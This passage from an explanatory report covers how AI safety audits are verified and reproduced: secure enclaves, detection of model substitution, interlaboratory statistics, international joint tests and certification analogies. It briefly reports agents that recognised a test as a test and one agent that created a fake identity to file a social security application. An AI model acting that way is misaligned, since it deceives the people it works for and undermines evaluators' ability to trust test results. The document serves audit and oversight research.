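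The design also makes it harder for the developer to report only its best run. The developer can't practice on items it has never seen, and the auditor's code can draw the seeds inside the enclave. But the prototype outputs only a total score, so nobody can re-score the answers later. An auditor who wants a full run record would have to add code that exports the answers in encrypted form.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. They had to compress the weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits each to fit the model into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

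| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the same number of cores without one, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper's introduction gives a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for ordinary processors outside an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. This is still affordable for a small model. Generating 913 answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days and cost about $26.

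Compression is a bigger problem for the audit's validity. The compressed model scored 51.4% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and the uncompressed one scored 58.9%, though part of the gap arose because the two could handle different amounts of text at once. An enclave can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but it can't certify that they are equally safe.

Newer hardware reduces the need to compress the model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's protected mode for GPUs adds less than 7% to the work of running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost nothing for a 70-billion-parameter one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* argued in March 2026 that enclaves were impractical for large models because they had too little memory. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described protection that covers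 several GPUs and the links between them.

Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Repeating the audit on hardware from different makers would make a false result more likely to be noticed. It would also put the secrets at greater risk, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose them.

### The Google DeepMind pilot

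The private testing of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 used this kind of hardware, a single NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The pilot was the first to protect both one organization's proprietary model and another's secret prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. In the Google pilot, the research institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. AVERI's staff received the encrypted outputs and graded them, so the method can preserve answers for re-scoring.

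Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, also describe how either side can hide parts of its code. A program checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

The pilot didn't fully meet that standard. Some of Google's proprietary code was too difficult to replace with open-source functions, so AVERI accepted a set-up it couldn't fully inspect. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the exact operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's report. An enclave's guarantees normally fail only if the cloud provider and the hardware maker work together against the user. Here the cloud provider was also the developer under test, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than a reader would expect from the term "double-blind".

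The pilot was designed to protect the prompts and the weights, rather than to settle disputes over model versions. The report describes no step that links the weights in the enclave to those behind Google's public service. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power.

### Detecting a substitute through a public interface

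Customers of closed models rarely have access to an enclave, so an auditor checking which model they receive has to compare its answers with those of the audited model. Even replacing the model for some requests can matter. If the audited model fails 0.3% of the time and a cheaper one fails 8% of the time, sending 10% of requests to the cheaper model raises the overall failure rate to about 1.1%, above a 1% limit.

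Statistical tests for substitution collect answers from a trusted reference and from the suspect service, then check whether the same model could plausibly have produced both. Honest providers use different hardware and software, so a good test must tolerate those differences. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian et al., 2026) tested real providers of two model families. Its method met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest services and detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. It took a few minutes of GPU time and cost a few cents in fees.

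Some tests don't need the model's weights. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official interface, using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also works from text alone. It uses a small pilot to predict how many requests an audit will need, then estimates the share of traffic going to another model.

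These methods are weaker when the two models are similar. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that tests based only on outputs often fail against realistic substitution, because related models can behave alike. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier test that generated 100 reference answers per prompt and still couldn't reliably tell an 8-bit version from the original. Such a small change may not matter for safety, but the auditor would have to measure the failure rate again to find out.

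The choice of reference is just as important, because a match with the official interface shows that a reseller is honest but not that the developer tested the model behind that interface. To check that, the auditor needs reference answers from the model that the developer put through safety testing. Brundage and colleagues recommend such statistical signatures for the second of their four levels of audit, along with repeating a sample of the developer's own tests. They warn that audits at the two lowest levels are better at finding mistakes than deliberate deception.

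Even identical weights don't guarantee identical behavior, because the developer may have changed a filter, the system prompt or the rules for choosing between models. A substitution test may detect that something changed without showing what. A developer could also recognize the auditor's account and send its requests to the audited model while giving other users a different one, so the auditor should use ordinary accounts and harmless prompts that look like normal traffic.

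### What auditors can use now

| Method | What a good result proves | Cheating it addresses | Use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor-drawn seeds, with every run counted | The score comes from new draws, if the auditor can confirm that the developer used the seeds | Reporting the best run | No known use in a published audit |
| Token-DiFR | The tokens are consistent with the agreed weights, settings and seeds | Testing another model, or replacing answers | Researchers' checks of open-weight models |
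| Attestable Audits | A specific test ran on a specific model, if the hardware is secure | Swapping the model or the test code, or training on the test items | A prototype, and a 2026 pilot of a similar method |
| Substitution tests | The service behaves like the reference, within the test's power to detect differences | Serving customers a different model | Researchers' checks of commercial services |

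None of these methods is yet a routine part of safety audits. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says that protected hardware is ready for production, but that developers and evaluators still have to build and test the software that would give auditors deeper access to a model.

For a closed model, an auditor could combine a test in a secure enclave with a check after release. The developer would load the model into the enclave, where the auditor's code would draw the seeds and run the safety test. In the same session, the auditor would collect several hundred answers to harmless prompts. After release, the auditor would send those prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compare the new answers with the earlier ones. A developer that won't agree to an enclave can still give each model version a fixed identifier and state in writing which version it tested and which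 it serves. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using an arbitrary identifier, since it needn't reveal anything about how the model works. The identifier would make honest mix-ups easier to find, though it wouldn't stop a developer from lying.

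## Repeating the audit in a second laboratory and judging disagreement

Once an auditor has confirmed which model it tested, a second laboratory can repeat the test. The failure rate it measures will rarely match the auditor's exactly, so someone has to decide whether the difference matters. Testing laboratories face the same problem when two of them measure lead in the same batch of drinking water, and they have standard ways of handling it.

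### What accredited laboratories have to do

ISO/IEC 17025 is the main international standard for testing laboratories. Its current edition (ISO, 2017) has separate clauses on validating methods, keeping technical records and evaluating measurement uncertainty. Validating a method means showing that it suits its purpose. For an AI audit, this would include showing that the test finds failures in a model known to have them.

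ISO/IEC 17025 requires records that allow someone to repeat the work "under conditions as close as possible to the original", according to *7.5 Technical Records*, which restates the clause. Laboratories must also agree on a decision rule with the customer and account for uncertainty from sampling, as LabRulez's *A new ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories* explains. In an AI audit, sampling includes the choice of prompts.

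*An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes uncertainty as a "margin of doubt" attached to a result. Suppose a laboratory sends a model 1,600 different prompts and counts 32 failures, a rate of 2.0%. The standard error from sampling is 0.35 percentage points. The laboratory also estimates an error of 0.2 points from grading, based on checks of its judge model. If the two errors are independent, they combine to √(0.35² + 0.2²), or about 0.4 points. Doubling this gives a roughly 95% confidence interval, so the laboratory reports 2.0% ± 0.8 points. When the sources of error interact in complicated ways, the laboratory can instead simulate the whole measurement many times.

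National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check laboratories against the standard. Their assessors examine the methods, records and staff, watch some of the tests and return regularly. Accreditation covers only a published list of tests, called the laboratory's scope. It is therefore good evidence that a laboratory can perform a particular method competently, but not that the method suits the customer's question.

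### How far apart two laboratories' results can be

The ISO 5725 standards specify how to run and analyze a study in which several laboratories measure the same thing, according to *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026). They treat each result as a sum of three parts:

result = overall mean + laboratory effect + run-to-run error

The laboratory effect is the same in every run at one laboratory. A stricter grading guide or a lower token limit would produce one. The run-to-run error changes each time. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out the model formally. It assumes that the two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

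reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Suppose three laboratories each run a refusal test five times. Their mean failure rates are 2%, 3% and 4%, and the runs within each laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The calculation has four steps:

1. The variance of the three means is ((2 − 3)² + (3 − 3)² + (4 − 3)²) / 2 = 1.00.
2. Run-to-run error accounts for 0.5² / 5 = 0.05 of that, because each mean averages five runs.
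3. The between-laboratory variance is the remaining 0.95.
4. The reproducibility variance is 0.95 + 0.5² = 1.20, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.1 points.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI, gives a formula that reaches the same 1.20 in one step.

Two single results from different laboratories should differ by no more than about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 × √2) 95% of the time, which is 3.1 points in this example. For two runs in the same laboratory, the limit is 1.4 points. A gap of 2.5 points would therefore be a warning sign only if both runs came from the same laboratory.

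Extra runs don't remove the laboratory effect. A laboratory that ran the test 100 times would reduce its run-to-run error to 0.05 points, but its result would still typically differ from the overall mean by about one point. Error bars based only on these runs would be far too narrow for comparing laboratories.

Three laboratories are also too few to measure the laboratory effect well. If laboratory effects follow a bell curve, the data in this example are consistent with a between-laboratory standard deviation of anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 points. The model also assumes that every laboratory has the same run-to-run variance, which is only roughly true of failure rates. For the same number of runs, the standard deviation due to chance is about 1.4 times as large for a 4% failure rate as for a 2% rate.

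Anyone comparing published figures should check how each source defines "reproducibility variance". In some industrial studies of measuring instruments, the term means only the between-laboratory part, which would be 0.95 here instead of 1.20.

### Proficiency testing and the E_n score

In proficiency testing, an organizer sends portions of one sample to many laboratories, which test them without seeing each other's results. The organizer then compares each result with a reference value. A laboratory whose result is far from that value has to find out why.

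One common measure is the E_n score, which divides the gap between two results by their combined uncertainty:

E_n = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

The x values are the results and the U values are their 95% margins. A score above 1 means the stated uncertainties don't explain the gap. Suppose the first laboratory reported 2.0% ± 0.8 and a second reports 3.5% ± 0.9. The score is 1.5 / √(0.8² + 0.9²) = 1.25, so the two results disagree. Either the laboratories' tests differed in some way or one laboratory understated its uncertainty.

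The auditor has to know whether the figures after "±" are 95% margins or standard errors. If they were standard errors, the 95% margins would be about twice as wide and the score would fall to 0.62, which counts as agreement.

The formula works poorly for very rare failures because their uncertainty is lopsided. The audit in the earlier example found three failures in 913 trials and passed the model, since its plan allowed four. A second laboratory that found nine failures in 913 trials would fail the model under the same plan. But if the true rate were the same in both laboratories, a combined total of 12 failures would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time, so the laboratories can reach opposite verdicts even when their results don't clearly disagree. The second laboratory alone would need to find 12 failures for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5%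 level.

### The International Network's joint tests

The International Network has published three joint tests. The first shows how much small differences in test setup can change a score. In October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than five points, according to *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, which the Network published under its former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The teams shared their code and logs and found two causes: the rule for extracting answers from the text and the limit on answer length. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% ± 0.5. Britain's was 94.8% ± 0.6.

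The margins match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 questions. If that is what they represent, the British and US scores have an E_n of about 1.0, which is borderline. But both teams used the same questions, so much of the sampling error is common to both scores and cancels out, and the gap between them is probably real. Singapore and the United States used the same worked examples in their prompts, which may be why their scores are so close.

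A reading test called SQuAD2.0 produced a larger gap, and this time the teams had deliberately chosen different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with the British team's basic instructions and 77.5 when the Singaporean team added four worked examples. It scored 82.7 for the US team, which spent longer refining its prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. None of these prompts was a mistake, so a claim that a model "scores 80 on SQuAD2.0" is incomplete unless it includes the prompt and how much effort the tester put into refining it.

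The second test, in early 2025, covered harmful requests in ten languages. Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in all ten. Australia repeated the test in Mandarin and Japan in Japanese, using the same settings but slightly different serving set-ups. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. These figures come from one run per language, after trial runs in a few languages had looked consistent.

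Grading clearly contributed to laboratory effects. French and English graders gave different verdicts on answers with similar content because they disagreed about how much detail made an answer usable. In Korea, the same reviewer sometimes reached a different verdict on a second reading.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand. This time the members agreed on prompts and software before testing, so they didn't have to reconcile their logs afterward (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

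In one strand of the Network's July 2025 agent tests, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. Verdicts from two judge models differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

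In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks. They started from a common set-up, with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect on success rates, but higher temperatures significantly lowered one model's rate. In the fraud and leakage strand, Korea varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found no significant effect on the pass rate. An auditor therefore can't assume that changing a setting will have little effect just because it did in another test.

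An audit can list many participants even if only a few of them ran the test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each institute did in the three exercises and finds that the leading institutes also ran the models. Kenya and Canada contributed translations, grading and analysis, and Kenya also wrote new fraud tasks, but there is no record of either running a model. The fraud and leakage report names nine participants, but its main results come only from Singapore's runs.

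### Two pipelines for the same twelve scenarios

In June 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes came closest to a true two-laboratory repeat. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six written by each institute. In one, an agent schedules a meeting with another company and must leave out of the invitation a note about possibly suing that company.

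Both institutes used the same agents, judge model and grading criteria, and ran each scenario ten times per agent, but each built its own software. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the simulated user a question, while Singapore's spoke to the user directly. Korea connected some scenarios to live services, while Singapore used simulated services.

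The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing. The E_n scores are calculated from the published counts, treating runs as independent.

| Agent and scenarios | Singapore's result | Korea's result | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, Singapore's scenarios | 16.7% | 15.0% | 0.13 |
| Model B, Singapore's scenarios | 58.3% | 35.0% | 1.34 |
| Model C, Singapore's scenarios | 23.3% | 26.7% | 0.22 |
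| Model A, Korea's scenarios | 21.4% | 20.0% | 0.10 |
| Model B, Korea's scenarios | 36.4% | 31.7% | 0.27 |
| Model C, Korea's scenarios | 19.2% | 18.3% | 0.06 |

Five of the six pairs agree closely. The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where almost all of the difference is in correctness. The agent avoided every leak in 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, but it completed the whole task correctly in only 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. The disagreement therefore affects a claim about useful work, but not one about leaks.

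Close combined scores can conceal different results. On Korea's scenarios, Model C's combined scores from the two laboratories differ by less than a point, but it completed the task correctly in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of Korea's. In Korea's runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria never came into play (2.5% in Singapore's), often because the agent hadn't reached the risky step. Singapore also excluded 17 unfinished runs from its results for these scenarios, while Korea excluded none. Baek and colleagues conclude that scores are difficult to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same scenarios.

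Ten runs of each scenario are enough to detect only large differences. Each percentage in the table has a margin of roughly 9 to 13 points, so E_n could be below 1 even when the two laboratories differ by ten points or more. Two laboratories need a far larger test to show agreement within five points.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Two laboratories that disagree should look for the cause in a fixed order: model version, settings, scaffold, scoring and then chance. They can check the first two by comparing run records alone. If the versions differ, comparing anything else is of little use until both laboratories have tested the same version.

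The laboratories compare the exact model names, test dates and numerical formats to check whether they tested the same version. If the model is hosted, both can also send it the same fixed prompts on the same day. If those answers agree but the original results didn't, the model may have changed between the two tests.

A second laboratory that copies the temperature but not the other sampling settings could get a very different score. In the Network's cybersecurity tests, one model performed worse at high temperatures and another did not. The second model had two further settings, top-p and top-k, that ruled out unlikely tokens, while the first could sample from the full range. Seah and colleagues suggest that these settings explain the difference.

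To check whether the scaffold software explains a disagreement about an agent, each laboratory runs the other's software on a few of the items where their results differ most. If Singapore's software produced Singapore's results on Korea's computers, the cause would have to be in the software. The laboratories could then swap one component at a time, such as the simulated user or the step limit, to find the cause.

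To check whether scoring explains a gap in failure rates, each laboratory grades the other's stored answers. Suppose the first laboratory reported 2.0% and the second 3.5%. If the second finds a failure rate of 3.4% in the first one's answers, nearly all of the gap comes from grading, and the two should compare their grading guides on the answers where they disagree. If the second also finds about 2.0%, the answers themselves differ. This check takes little effort, so the laboratories can start it early.

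After correcting any faults, the laboratories recalculate the E_n score. If an unexplained gap remains, they can each run a new test, of a size they agree on beforehand, to check whether the gap was due to chance. Chance is best considered last, because it is easy to accept an explanation that blames neither laboratory. Still, it is often the real explanation. In Intercode, one of the Network's two sets of cybersecurity tasks, the same model both succeeded and failed over ten attempts on about half the tasks.

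The laboratories should seal their results before comparing them. Singapore found its GSM8K faults only because its score looked wrong next to the others, so the earlier warning about looking for faults only after a disagreement also applies here. The Network published Singapore's scores from before and after the correction, so readers can see how much of the agreement came after it.

### When laboratories agree and are both wrong

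Laboratories that share a faulty test item will reproduce the fault. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten attempts, probably because the test environment couldn't download a file that an ordinary browser could reach. That result is perfectly repeatable by the usual measures, but it is weak evidence of either model's ability.

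An item can also be valid in one country and not in another. The language test included a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to check whether models help users violate copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Laboratories using the original answer key would agree with each other but mark a lawful answer as a failure.

Judge models cause the same problem on a larger scale. In the Japanese part of that test, people judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge model flagged only 41 of them. Two laboratories that relied on this judge would both report a failure rate of about 10%, half the rate that people found. The true gap may differ, because the people could see the judge's verdicts while grading. In the later agent test, the Network kept the judge verdicts off the main grading sheet.

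If a model recognizes a test as a test in every laboratory, repeating it can't correct for that. In the English part of the agent test, at least two runs of one model and five of the other showed signs of this. One agent created a fake identity and used it to submit a social security application, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". An agent may behave worse than it would with a customer if it thinks nothing is real, or better if it thinks it is being examined.

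Baek and colleagues tried to keep agents from recognizing a simulation by hiding file paths and web addresses that would reveal it, but some agents still behaved as if they had noticed. Laboratories can learn more by deliberately using different environments. If one uses a realistic copy of a company's systems and the other an obviously artificial one, a gap between their results suggests that how real the environment looks affects the agents' behavior.

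When two laboratories share more of their setup, a disagreement between them is easier to explain, but their agreement is weaker evidence. The second laboratory can get some of both benefits by first re-running part of the first laboratory's test, then doing an independent re-test with a different judge and software.

### Where the laboratory comparison breaks down

The ISO 5725 model works best when laboratories make independent mistakes. AI testers tend to use the same few judge models, public benchmarks and testing programs. Their shared mistakes move every result in the same direction, so they don't show up in the between-laboratory variance. A small variance is therefore weaker evidence that the results are correct in AI than it would be among chemists with separately calibrated instruments.

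AI audits also lack reference samples. The organizer of a water test can add a known amount of lead to a sample, but nobody knows a language model's true rate of helping with weapons requests. The test methods are unsettled too. The Network's written guidance excludes agent tests, red-teaming and tests of a model's propensities, according to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). UK AISI says the Network's next round of best practices will pay particular attention to agents. Until there is an agreed method for testing agents, an accreditation body has little to assess a laboratory against.

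AI test items become less useful once models have trained on them. NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, announced in July 2026, addresses this by testing models on data that their developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the program will start with models that process both images and text. In proficiency testing, many laboratories test the same item, whereas in this program one laboratory tests many models. The program can reveal that a developer trained on the test, but a fault in NIST's own scoring could affect every model, and only a second laboratory would be likely to notice it.

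An AI developer can also refuse to give a second laboratory access to a closed model, whereas a water company usually can't stop one from taking a sample. Adan and colleagues argue that evaluators are independent only if they can run and repeat tests themselves, without depending on someone who could withdraw the means to do so. By that standard, few laboratories today could independently repeat an audit of a closed model.

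AI laboratories have an easier job in some ways than laboratories that test water, because two of them can test exact copies of an open-weight model, while two bottles of water always differ slightly. They can also exchange complete records and rerun each other's code, which made it possible to resolve the GSM8K gap.

These advantages would make proficiency tests for AI laboratories fairly cheap to set up. An organizer could check each laboratory's scoring by sending them all the same 1,000 stored answers, which a panel of experts had already graded. It could check the rest of the process with a dummy system that gives a prepared harmful answer to a random 3% of requests and refuses all others. A laboratory that sent 1,000 requests and reported a failure rate of 1.5% would almost certainly have missed some of the harmful answers, even if every other laboratory had reported the same figure.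 The dummy wouldn't reveal whether a laboratory writes good prompts. To test that, the organizer would need a real model with a weakness that it knows about but hides from the laboratories, like the reference models that Kaur recommends for attack campaigns.

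## Issuing a finding and keeping it valid when the system changes

Once the results are confirmed, the auditor has to state what they show and how long readers can rely on them. Some developers change their systems every few weeks, so a finding can soon be out of date. Certifiers of aircraft software, security products and encryption tools have dealt with both problems for decades.

### What software certificates cover

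DO-178C is the main standard for software on commercial aircraft. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software meets US aviation rules. A safety assessment of the aircraft assigns each piece of software a level, from A (the worst consequences if it fails) to E (no safety effect). The level determines which objectives the developer has to meet. The developer writes requirements, tests the software against them and keeps evidence of meeting each objective.

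The developer also has to check how much of the code the tests executed, and Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* gives the requirements for each level. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the code raises the wing spoilers if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has armed the system. Two tests satisfy level B, one with both conditions true and one with both false. Level A needs three tests: both true, only the first true, and only the second true.

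DO-178C warns that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). The evidence shows that the developer followed a demanding process and that the software meets its requirements. The earlier safety assessment addresses whether those requirements are safe. Holloway notes that when DO-178C came out, nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading, as its design allowed, which showed how much depends on the requirements.

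An AI auditor can use similar evidence about process, such as records of who approved a release and what tests they had seen. Code coverage is much less useful because a language model's behavior depends on its weights. A single prompt can run nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the model will respond to the next one.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor lists its security claims and the conditions of use in a security target. A licensed laboratory checks the product against that document, and a national body issues the certificate. The scheme's seven assurance levels indicate how thoroughly the laboratory evaluated the product. A product with modest claims can therefore earn a high level, so anyone relying on the certificate has to read the claims as well as the level.

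The United States and Canada run a validation program for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. Each certificate names the exact module version and the platforms on which a laboratory tested it, and normally lasts five years. If the vendor fixes a bug, the certificate doesn't cover the new version until the program has processed the change. An agency that must use validated modules may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate. AI certificates tied to exact versions would create the same problem whenever a developer repaired a safeguard.

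### Why testing alone can't rule out a catastrophe

Aviation authorities set a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, although DO-178C doesn't measure such failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that at this rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The target isn't excessive, since each aircraft has many critical systems.

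Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours of operation without a failure, by the same rule of three that applies to harmful answers. One copy of the software would take about 340,000 years to run that long, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two apparent shortcuts. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as its developers remove bugs, then extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that it would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years. The other is to have separate teams write several versions, which then vote on each output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two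 will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence would predict, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to a similar target would take about 1.3 years. Many AI tests are fast in this sense, and auditors can run them in parallel. Three billion trials would cost $15 million at half a cent per answer, which a large developer could afford, but $600 billion for agent tasks that cost $200 each.

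Even the cheaper test would leave serious doubts. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubt was now whether the test software and the method of detecting failures could be trusted. In an AI audit, the judge model detects the failures. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, people would have to read 300,000 answers, and they still wouldn't know how many real failures it had missed. The prompts would also have to resemble future use, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

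*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that doubt about whether tests are independent can raise the amount of testing needed beyond what is feasible. A few early failures can help, because as successes accumulate after them, the assessor can rule out that every test was bound to give the same result.

Daniels and Tudor reject most attempts to give software a failure rate. They describe a program that mishandles leap days, which could run without an error from March 1, 2016 to February 28, 2020, about 35,000 hours, and then fail the next day. Littlewood and Strigini had answered similar objections in 2011, arguing that probability is the natural way to express uncertainty. A stochastic model does have a failure rate on a defined set of requests, and an auditor can estimate it. But like the leap-day program, a model may behave well until it meets a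 condition that was missing from the test.

Testing alone therefore can't support a claim that an AI system will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion uses. The 913-trial test in the earlier example supports only a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, a limit ten million times higher.

### Other evidence for claims about catastrophes

The best way to narrow the gap is to avoid relying on the model alone. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidance assumed safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so a plant with a stricter target needed separate protection. An AI developer can add an output filter, require human approval for an agent's most dangerous actions, or deny the agent access to equipment that could cause mass harm.

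The auditor has to measure how these barriers work together. Suppose a model complies with one dangerous request in 1,000, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. A request disguised as fiction may get past both. If the filter misses 10% of the harmful answers this model produces, the combined rate is one in 10,000. The auditor should therefore test the filter on those answers instead of easier examples.

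The auditor can also test whether the model can cause the harm at all. If experts can't get useful help from a version without safeguards, how often the model refuses matters less. But the experts may have missed a better method, and the argument weakens as models become more capable.

A developer's good track record adds only limited evidence that its next model will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, someone with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, a developer with ten safe models in a row would still have a 1 in 12 chance of failing with the next, even if the new model resembled the old ones. Mathematical proofs can give strong evidence about small components, such as the code that blocks an action until a person approves it, but a proof covers only a formal description of the system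 and its surroundings.

Assessors can combine these kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that developers should produce quantitative safety cases, which would let society limit how often harms of each size may occur. These numbers are hard to justify. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which counts earlier evidence but assumes the least favorable starting beliefs consistent with it. For self-driving cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that this method could make the required mileage feasible if confidence was already fairly high. Each software version would still need some road testing.

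Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining evidence helps but often leaves a gap of several orders of magnitude. An auditor facing such a gap should report the failure rate the evidence supports and let someone with the authority to do so decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

### Rebuilding a model from its inputs

A version number identifies a model but doesn't show how the developer made it. Reproducible builds partly solve this problem for ordinary software. A compiler turns source code into the file that a computer runs. If everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file, outsiders can confirm where a published file came from. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that without this check, a compromised build server could insert code that appears nowhere in the source.

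An equivalent for model weights would require the exact training data, the code that prepared it, the training settings, the random draws, the software versions and the type of hardware. Hatta proposes seven requirements. Developers would list every input in machine-readable form, make training deterministic or state how much the result may vary, and specify the hardware and software. Independent organizations would rebuild models and publish hashes of the results. Systems that modify themselves would also need a signed log of every change, and their modified training code would have to remain reproducible, which Hatta calls a research target. Finally, the arrangement would have to be affordable.

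Researchers have exactly reproduced six open-source deep-learning models and one commercial one. Fully rebuilding one of the largest language models would mean paying for its training twice, and privacy or copyright law may prevent the developer from sharing the training data. Hatta suggests starting with small models and rebuilding only samples of the training process.

An auditor working on the developer's premises could check an update by starting from a sealed copy of the previous weights and repeating only the latest fine-tuning. If the result matched the updated model, that would show that the update contained the training the developer disclosed and nothing else. The auditor would still have to test the updated model, because an accurately rebuilt model can be unsafe.

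### Four levels of assurance

A finding also needs to show how much the auditor relied on claims taken on trust from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The table gives examples of what an auditor could conclude at each level, what the audit could miss, and a rough cost.

| Level | Time and access | Possible conclusion | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
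|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign of reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skilled prompting to reveal; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper model access | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
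| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access and extensive monitoring | The company did no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
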